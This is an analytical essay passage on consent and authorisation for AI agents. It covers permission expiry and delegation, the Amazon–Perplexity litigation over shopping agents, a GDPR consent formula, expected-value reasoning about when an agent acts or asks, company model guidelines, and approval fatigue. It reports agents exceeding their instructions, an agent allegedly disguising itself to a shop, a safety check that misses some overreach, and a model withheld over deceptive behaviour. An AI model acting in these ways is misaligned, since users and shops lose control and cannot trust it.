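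In the model, a permission doesn't lapse with time. If a mother tells her son he may take the car and then goes to sleep, he still has permission at midnight. This works for a car, but less well for the old man's listening device. He may agree to it at 75 but have dementia at 80 and no longer remember the device or know how to object to it. An expiry condition protects him without relying on his memory. It can be any fact the system can check, such as a year having passed since someone last explained the device to him and asked whether he still agrees.

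Withdrawing consent works only if the withdrawal reaches the part of the system that acts on it. Users of Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, sued the company on 27 November 2026. According to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*, they allege that it kept collecting the address of every website they visited after they had switched the collection off. Whether or not the allegation is true, a settings page in any such system can record a withdrawal while another component keeps running without checking it. A specification should require the component that uses the data to check the permission each time.

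The model also ties consent to one receiver, so Tom can't hand the keys to his sister. That is a sensible default, but it causes difficulty when AI agents give parts of a job to other agents, as they often do. Ruth, the woman with depression, might let her agent read her email to find tax documents, and the agent might pass the work to a second one that specialises in tax. If she has agreed only to the first agent, the second has no permission to read anything.

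Ruth could grant a separate permission to delegate, on the condition that the second agent does no more than the first and stops no later. In symbols, scope(second) ⊆ scope(first). Her agent also has to keep a list of every agent it has let in. Otherwise, Ruth could withdraw her permission and the tax agent would go on reading.

### When an agent enters someone else's service

Some acts need permission from more than one person. In Singh's example, a software agent needs consent from its user, Alice, and from her friends before it posts a picture of them together. Apeiron and colleagues assume for simplicity that every resource has a single owner. That assumption also fails when a shopper sends an agent into an online shop, because the money and the password are hers but the servers belong to the shop.

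Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about such a case. Perplexity's Comet has an assistant that can log in to a shopper's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, and a federal judge temporarily barred the assistant in March 2026. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser. A federal appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on whether AI agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

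The ruling depended on the meaning of "access", as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. American hacking law applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The assistant takes screenshots on the shopper's machine, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

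That still leaves open whether Amazon has consented. If the shopper is the one who enters, she needs Amazon's permission, and the judges left Amazon free to set rules in its terms of use. Amazon has since relied on those terms. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told shoppers that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions they had agreed to (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Few of them will have read those conditions. But a shopper who sees the message and sends the agent back knows about them, like Verio taking another apple after reading the sign.

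Amazon argues that a shop should be able to decline an agent, as a restaurant can decline to work with a delivery app. It also says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see their passwords. Perplexity argues that people should be free to choose their own AI, and that Amazon objects because agents don't look at its ads. Both sides are partly right, because a shopper can let an agent use her account but can't waive the shop's rights on its behalf.

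A specification can require two entries, one for the user's permission and one for the service's, and forbid the agent to infer the service's permission from the user's. It doesn't have to settle how much control shops should have over agents to do this. It should also require the agent to identify itself, because a shop that mistakes the agent for a human customer has had no chance to refuse it.

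In September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in its lawsuit against Perplexity, accusing the company of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). On 1 December, the judge dismissed some claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

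### A formula for "freely given"

Santos, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning*, translated European guidance on consent under the GDPR into logic. They defined freely given consent, F, as:

F = ¬P ∧ ¬C ∧ G ∧ ¬D

The letters stand for the parts of the GDPR test. P is power imbalance, C is conditionality (bundling the request with other terms), G is granularity (a separate choice for each purpose), and D is detriment.

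The printed formula contains a mistake. Santos and colleagues word requirement D as "The data subject can refuse or withdraw consent and incur no detriment", but the formula uses ¬D, which is then true only if people do suffer for refusing. On this requirement, a program that followed the formula literally would accept consent from an employee who would lose her job by refusing and reject it from one who could refuse safely. Either D must mean "there is a detriment", or the ¬ must be removed.

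A less obvious problem with P, the power imbalance, is that it drops out once the formula follows the guidance. As they summarise it, the guidance allows consent despite a power imbalance if the organisation can show that refusing brings no detriment. If N means "no detriment", the formula should be (¬P ∨ N) ∧ ¬C ∧ G ∧ N. Since N has to be true anyway, this reduces to ¬C ∧ G ∧ N. A power imbalance can still affect how much proof the organisation needs, but a formula of true and false statements can't express that.

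Four further requirements apply to consent as a whole: it must be specific, informed, unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as it was to give. None of the eight requirements addresses the person's capacity to consent, so consent from someone too drunk to read could meet them all.

Santos and colleagues then tested whether language models could check the eight requirements. GPT-3.5 wrote short app descriptions, based on real app store listings, that each met or broke one requirement. Two researchers who hadn't helped design this process decided whether each description met or broke its requirement. The models then judged 300 of the descriptions, and one of the prompts gave these results.

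| Share of correct answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All descriptions | 76.1% | 95.6% |
| Descriptions that met the requirement | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Descriptions that broke it | 48.6% | 93.2% |
| Conditionality only | 76.1% | 79.7% |
| Detriment only | 84.9% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 reached 93.1% with a different prompt that included a worked example and told it to explain its reasoning first. Conditionality was the hardest requirement for both models and the one the researchers disagreed about most. Conditionality depends on whether the service needs the data, which a description may not make clear.

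These scores probably overstate how well the models do. About two-thirds of the descriptions contained a sentence about whether the app met the requirement, so a model could sometimes find the answer in the text. Each description also tested only one requirement, while a real consent request has to meet all eight. If GPT-4's errors were independent, it would get all eight right for only about 68% of apps, based on the product of its eight scores.

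Both models date from 2023, so the results are out of date. Later models predict social norms very well, but as the privacy tests showed, they don't always act on those norms. A model that can spot a flaw in a description of a consent screen might still ignore a refusal during a task.

### Written rules or general judgement

An anonymous commenter on Sweeney's proposal objected that a model able to understand definitions like these may not need them. The commenter argued that an AI that can apply a long list of rules in ordinary language could instead follow a single instruction to act on what people value or would endorse after long reflection. Working out what that instruction implies is the same kind of task as predicting the effects of an action, which the AI must do anyway.

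Sweeney replied that the first AGIs may not be able to work out a coherent set of human values, since no human has managed it, but that ordinary people can still tell what lying and stealing are. The weaker AI could therefore check plans against explicit rules even if it couldn't follow an order such as "Always do what a wise version of me would want you to do".

The reader accepted that a weak checker might answer simple questions, such as whether a step in a plan directly kills someone. But many items on Sweeney's list are far harder. A system has to reason about a plan's effects on the whole world to judge whether it fails to spare some distant person major emotional pain. A checker able to do that could probably understand the single instruction too. The reader added that neither a list nor a single sentence makes an AI care about following it. Sweeney agreed that others would have to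 solve that problem first.

The reader has the stronger case on ability, and more so now than in 2024, because the systems that people would put in charge of plans already understand ordinary language well. But consent is an awkward example for the single instruction. Nadia might well endorse Tom's trip to the beach if she thought about it, but she hasn't permitted it, and as Renzo argues, a good prediction of her answer can't replace the answer itself. The reader could reply that people would also endorse a rule that others must ask before borrowing their cars. That seems right, but then the AI has to work out the rules of consent for itself, and someone still has to check that it got them right.

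Written definitions can be checked for mistakes. Anyone can read Sweeney's wording and see that it overlooks children, or run the car example through the Apeiron model and find the missing deadline. But a program would apply the misprinted formula literally, while a person of ordinary judgement would see that consent can't require people to suffer for refusing. A designer could therefore use a language model to look for such absurdities in the rules, and keep the record of who permitted what in a fixed form that the model can't reinterpret.

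## Choosing whether to act, ask or refrain

An agent often has to decide what to do while parts of its consent record are marked "unknown". It may be fairly sure that nobody threatened its user, less sure that she knew what she was agreeing to, and unsure whether she was sober. It can act on the permission it seems to have, ask her, or refrain.

### Combining the conditions

Suppose the agent puts the probability that nobody coerced her at 0.98, that she had the relevant information at 0.90, and that she was in her right mind at 0.95. Her permission is valid only if all three conditions hold. If they are independent, so that failing one makes failing another no more likely, the agent can multiply the probabilities:

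0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.84

About one such permission in six is then invalid, although no single condition fails more than one time in ten.

If the three conditions are not independent, their separate probabilities give only a range for the probability that all three hold. Out of 1,000 such permissions, 20 involve coercion, 100 a lack of information and 50 an unfit state of mind. If no permission has more than one of these defects, 170 are invalid, and the probability is 0.83. If the coerced and unfit people are all among the 100 who lacked information, only 100 permissions are invalid, and the probability is 0.90. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a result near the bottom of this range, so it is a fairly cautious shortcut on average.

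It isn't cautious for people in distress, because distress can make all three conditions fail at once. A frightened man takes in less of what he hears, finds it harder to weigh, and may give in to a threat he would normally resist. The invented figures below have the same overall rates as before, but 10 of every 100 users are distressed. Within each group, the conditions are independent.

| Users | Not coerced | Informed | Right mind | All three |
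|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 calm | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 10 distressed | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| All 100 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The overall figure has risen from 0.84 to 0.87 because the defects now cluster in the same few people, but only about two of the ten distressed users have given valid permission. An agent that notices signs of distress should therefore lower all three estimates, not just its estimate that the user is in their right mind.

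These figures also assume that the user conveyed permission. If the agent infers this from her conduct, it may be wrong about that too. In the delivery robot's first town, customers who waved were happy with the arrangement 82% of the time. Multiplying 0.82 by 0.84 gives about 0.69.

### A simple calculation

Nadia, who lent Tom her car, also has a software agent. It finds a message from her that probably permits it to clear out her old photographs. Let *p* be the probability that she has validly permitted this, *B* the benefit of acting if she has, *H* the harm of acting if she hasn't, and *c* the cost of asking her. Refraining scores 0. If her answer would be completely reliable, the other two options score:

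Acting: pB − (1 − p)H

Asking: pB − c

If the agent asks Nadia, it gets the benefit whenever she has permitted the act and never causes the harm, but there is always the burden of the question. In the table, *p* is 0.95, *B* is 10 and *c* is 1. The harm is smaller if Nadia can restore the photographs.

| What the agent would do | H | Acting | Asking | Refraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the photographs to a bin | 10 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0 |
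| Delete them for good | 100 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 0 |

So the agent should move the photographs without asking, but ask before deleting them. The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has a common scale for comparing lost photographs with interrupted evenings.

Asking beats acting when (1 − p)H is greater than *c*, which here means *H* is above 20. The benefit is the same in both formulas and cancels out, so a more valuable task gives the agent no extra reason to skip the question. The benefit matters only in the comparison with refraining. Acting beats refraining when *p* is greater than H / (B + H), a threshold of 0.5 for moving the photographs and about 0.91 for deleting them.

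The formula works only if *p* is the probability that Nadia *has* given permission. If the agent had no message but was 95% confident that she would agree, it still wouldn't have her permission. The formula also slightly undervalues asking, because it assumes that anyone who hasn't yet permitted the act will say no, when some people will give permission once asked.

### When a "yes" isn't enough

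Now suppose it is one in the morning and Nadia has been drinking. There is a 95% chance that she will say yes, but a "yes" from her is valid only 90% of the time. For permanent deletion, asking and then acting on a "yes" scores:

0.95 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100) − 1 = −1.95

Refraining is the best option, with a score of 0. Acting without asking is even worse than asking, at −5.95, because the probability of valid permission is now at most 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. Even after hearing "yes", the agent would do better to refrain, since the expression in brackets comes to −1. A "yes" would have to be valid about 92% of the time for asking to break even.

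Asking can't remove a doubt about someone's state of mind, because the answer comes from the same mind. A delirious man who agrees five times hasn't given five times as much evidence of consent. Repeating the question doesn't help with coercion either if the person making the threat is in the room. But if the agent doubts that the person has the relevant information, it can include the missing fact in the question. The agent should therefore work out which condition it is unsure about before it asks.

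Waiting may solve the problem. If waiting until morning and then asking carries a total penalty of 4, and a sober "yes" is valid 99% of the time, this option scores about 4.5, which is better than all the others.

Refraining can also be harmful, as it was for the drunk man who needed a hotel room at midnight. If refraining scores −5 instead of 0 and the other numbers stay the same, asking scores −2.2 and becomes the best option. The agent should then act on a "yes" that it would otherwise be right to distrust.

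### Whether rights can be traded

Many philosophers would object to putting rights into such a sum. If *B* rises from 10 to 1,000 while *H* stays at 100, the formula favours acting even when the chance of permission is only 10%. A company that counted its own revenue as a benefit could justify ignoring Nadia's rights whenever it stood to earn enough. Counting only benefits to Nadia wouldn't solve the problem, because a surgeon could still justify an operation she didn't want if it would do her enough good.

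Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are "side constraints". They limit what people may do in pursuit of their goals, and no gain is large enough to cancel them. On this view, setting *H* higher won't fix the formula, because rights violations and benefits don't belong in the same sum.

The objection is stronger for software that makes the same choice many times. If the agent moves a million users' photographs without asking, and *p* is 0.95, it lacks valid permission from about 50,000 of those users. Any of them could reasonably object that a small gain for everyone else doesn't justify what the agent did to her.

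However, nobody is completely certain of another person's consent. A ban on any chance of violating a right would rule out nearly everything, including surgery on a patient who had signed all the consent forms. Nozick recognized this difficulty himself and asked how small the chance of a violation has to be before someone may impose that risk.

The formula also fails when someone has clearly refused. Suppose Nadia says no, and the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that she misread the question. If *B* is 100 and *H* is 10, acting scores 20 − 8 = 12, so the agent would overrule her. A specification needs a separate rule that a refusal stops the act, whatever the agent calculates.

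A designer could set a fixed threshold, letting the agent act only if *p* is at least 0.95, however large the benefit. An auditor can check this rule, and nobody can get around it by exaggerating the benefit. But it requires the same confidence for switching off a lamp as for removing a kidney, and it matches the formula only when a mistake would do 19 times as much harm as the act would do good. The designer could set higher thresholds for more dangerous acts. She would then have to judge harm, but she would do so in advance, and others could inspect her judgments. Any threshold also depends on accurate probabilities. If an agent's estimates of 0.97 are right only 85% of the time, it will often act when it shouldn't.

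Sweeney's levels have lexical priority, so no number of lesser breaches can outweigh a grave one. But almost every plan carries some chance of a grave breach, and if even a one-in-a-billion chance counts, it outweighs everything on the lower level. The agent could ignore chances below a cut-off, but the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pointed out in 2006 that risks below a cut-off can together exceed it. For example, if an agent acts 1,000 times, each with an independent 0.1% chance of invalid consent, there is a 63% chance that it violates someone's rights at least once.

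**Reasonable belief.** Under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, a man commits rape in English law only if the other person doesn't consent and he doesn't reasonably believe that they do. Previously, under a 1975 decision, an honest belief in consent was a defence even if it was unreasonable. Courts now judge whether the belief was reasonable from all the circumstances, including any steps he took to find out whether the other person consented, with no numerical threshold.

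This standard concerns blame. Singh adopts Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing (acting without the other person's consent) and culpability (acting without believing that she consents). Bolinger's doctor with the mistaken consent form did wrong but wasn't culpable.

The Act also lists circumstances in which a court presumes that there was neither consent nor a reasonable belief in it, unless there is enough evidence to put the matter in doubt. These include the person being asleep or someone threatening her with violence. A designer could use a similar list to stop an agent from acting in certain circumstances, without making it estimate whether a particular sleeping person might be an exception.

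"Reasonable" is vague, and a jury applies it after the event, whereas an agent needs an answer beforehand. But the law considers the steps someone took, which a fixed threshold ignores. Under a 95% threshold, an agent that is 95% sure of consent could act without asking even if asking would take five seconds, which hardly seems reasonable.

A designer can combine these approaches. Fixed rules can deal with refusals and known defects, and thresholds can determine how sure the agent must be before it acts. The calculation is most useful for deciding whether to ask. It is also least objectionable there, because the benefit cancels out, so it can't be used to justify a violation.

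### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how its models should handle authorisation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that since September 2025, an agent may act only with the user's "explicit or implicit agreement" about its actions, subgoals and costs. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* calls the result a "scope of autonomy" and says the platform should record it. It suggests recording which tools the agent may use, the most it may spend and the latest time it may act. Every scope must expire, and any agent that takes on part of the work must keep to the same limits and obey an order to stop.

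These rules go further than the Apeiron model on expiry and delegation, but the record has no named field for pressure on the user, what she knew or her state of mind.

OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), this means understanding what people want as well as the literal wording of their instructions. For example, when a user compares job offers, the model may assume that she still wants the predictable hours she once mentioned, as long as it states the assumption and lets her correct it.

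According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model can help a user think before he sends an angry email, but, as Renzo also holds, it must not treat its prediction of what he wants as a decision he has made. Before booking a business trip, for example, it proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. It may not exceed the agreed limits even if doing so would be better for the user.

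Another of Clubic's examples resembles a small Ulysses contract. A user has told the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model asks one question and places the order if he confirms that he wants an exception. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it doesn't ask, because his instruction was about his own impulses. Accepting his confirmation for the fondant gives his present wish priority over his earlier one, which seems right for a dessert but would do little to protect someone in a manic episode.

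The update also moved the rule about controlling side effects from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the user level. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi regrets this, although he reports an AI model's opinion that it changes little in practice. A user can waive her own protection but not other people's, so the change makes sense for side effects on her own files but less sense for side effects on others. Other root-level rules still apply, including ones against exposing private information.

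As thezvi notes, Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude, emphasises character and virtue, whereas the Model Spec relies on rules of action. The version published in January 2026 still gives specific guidance about approvals. If another agent without the authority to approve something passes on an approval, Claude should treat it only as a report that someone approved. Claude should also check approvals of harmful or irreversible acts against other information. This guidance would help in Bolinger's mistaken-form case, where the doctor relied on a nurse's report of a signature.

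The constitution's guidance on when to ask is similar to the calculation, but without numbers. Stopping a long task to wait for an answer can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to ask without stopping, or to keep its choices reversible. It should be most willing to pause just before a destructive action. Under the Model Spec of October 2025, the model should also prefer reversible steps. For example, if asked to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead.

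OpenAI and Anthropic both give guidance on vulnerable users, but it mostly concerns how the model talks to them. In October 2025, OpenAI added advice on responding to signs of delusion and mania without reinforcing false beliefs. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) then introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat a user as an adult unless there are signs otherwise, and should not guess someone's age from weak evidence. It should also generally lean towards respecting a person's choice to do something legal that endangers only themselves.

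None of this guidance provides a test for when mania, drink or dementia makes an instruction invalid. If Ruth, while severely depressed, told an agent to give away her flat, the agent would probably follow the rules about irreversible acts and ask her to confirm. She would say yes, and the agent still wouldn't know whether she was fit to decide.

The documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully follow the updated Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) cites a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over deceptive behaviour.

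### Approval fatigue

If an agent asks too often, people stop reading the questions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't show that people weren't paying attention, because most commands are harmless and careful users would approve most of them too.

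Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

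At those rates, a click on "approve" gives the agent almost no evidence that a command is safe. Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous and testers approve every safe one. An approval then lowers the chance that a command is dangerous only from 1% to about 0.87%, and after 50 prompts, only to about 0.95%. The wave in the delivery robot's first town was much stronger evidence than this explicit approval, even though it was an implicit signal.

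The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own code, since they had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was introducing a replacement for the prompts. But users' settings suggest that the problem also occurs outside the experiment. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A designer who asks about every small step may therefore end up with much broader permission than she would have requested.

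Whether a careless click counts as consent depends on the theory. On Bolinger's account it usually does, unless the receiver can tell that the person doesn't understand what she is doing. A company whose own tests show that people miss 95% of dangerous commands late in a session has good reason to suspect that someone who approves a command at that point doesn't understand what she is approving.

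Fatigue also makes *c* in the earlier calculation higher than it looks, because each question makes later answers less informative in addition to taking a few seconds. The Model Spec of October 2025 warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything automatically. Singh likewise wants agents to obtain explicit consent without making the process tedious.

An agent could ask less often by getting permission for a whole plan, then asking again only if it needs to do something the plan doesn't cover. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate suggests that people read plans, although the figures aren't directly comparable because someone who rejects a plan may just want a better one.

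OpenAI limits permission requests in its business products by type of act. According to the *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* release notes, by default ChatGPT reads from connected apps without asking, but asks before acts that could have important effects elsewhere, reveal sensitive information or be hard to reverse. These are mostly the acts for which *H* is large.

Anthropic instead replaced most of Claude Code's prompts with an automated check, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. It stopped 800 that testers had approved and let through only six that testers had stopped. On these figures, it protects users much better than the prompts did. But the user hasn't permitted a command just because the check allows it. Her permission has to come from what she asked the agent to do, and the check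 has to determine how far that permission extends.

In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the check let 17% of the actions through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by something the user had said. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The check is supposed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order.

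OpenAI still asks users explicitly before a purchase, and has made the question harder to answer by reflex. ChatGPT Wallet, announced in OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* in November 2026, shows the user the merchant, the items, the total and the card before she authorises a payment with her face or fingerprint. A face scan is good evidence of who is paying, but it doesn't show whether she is in her right mind or, for example, drunk.
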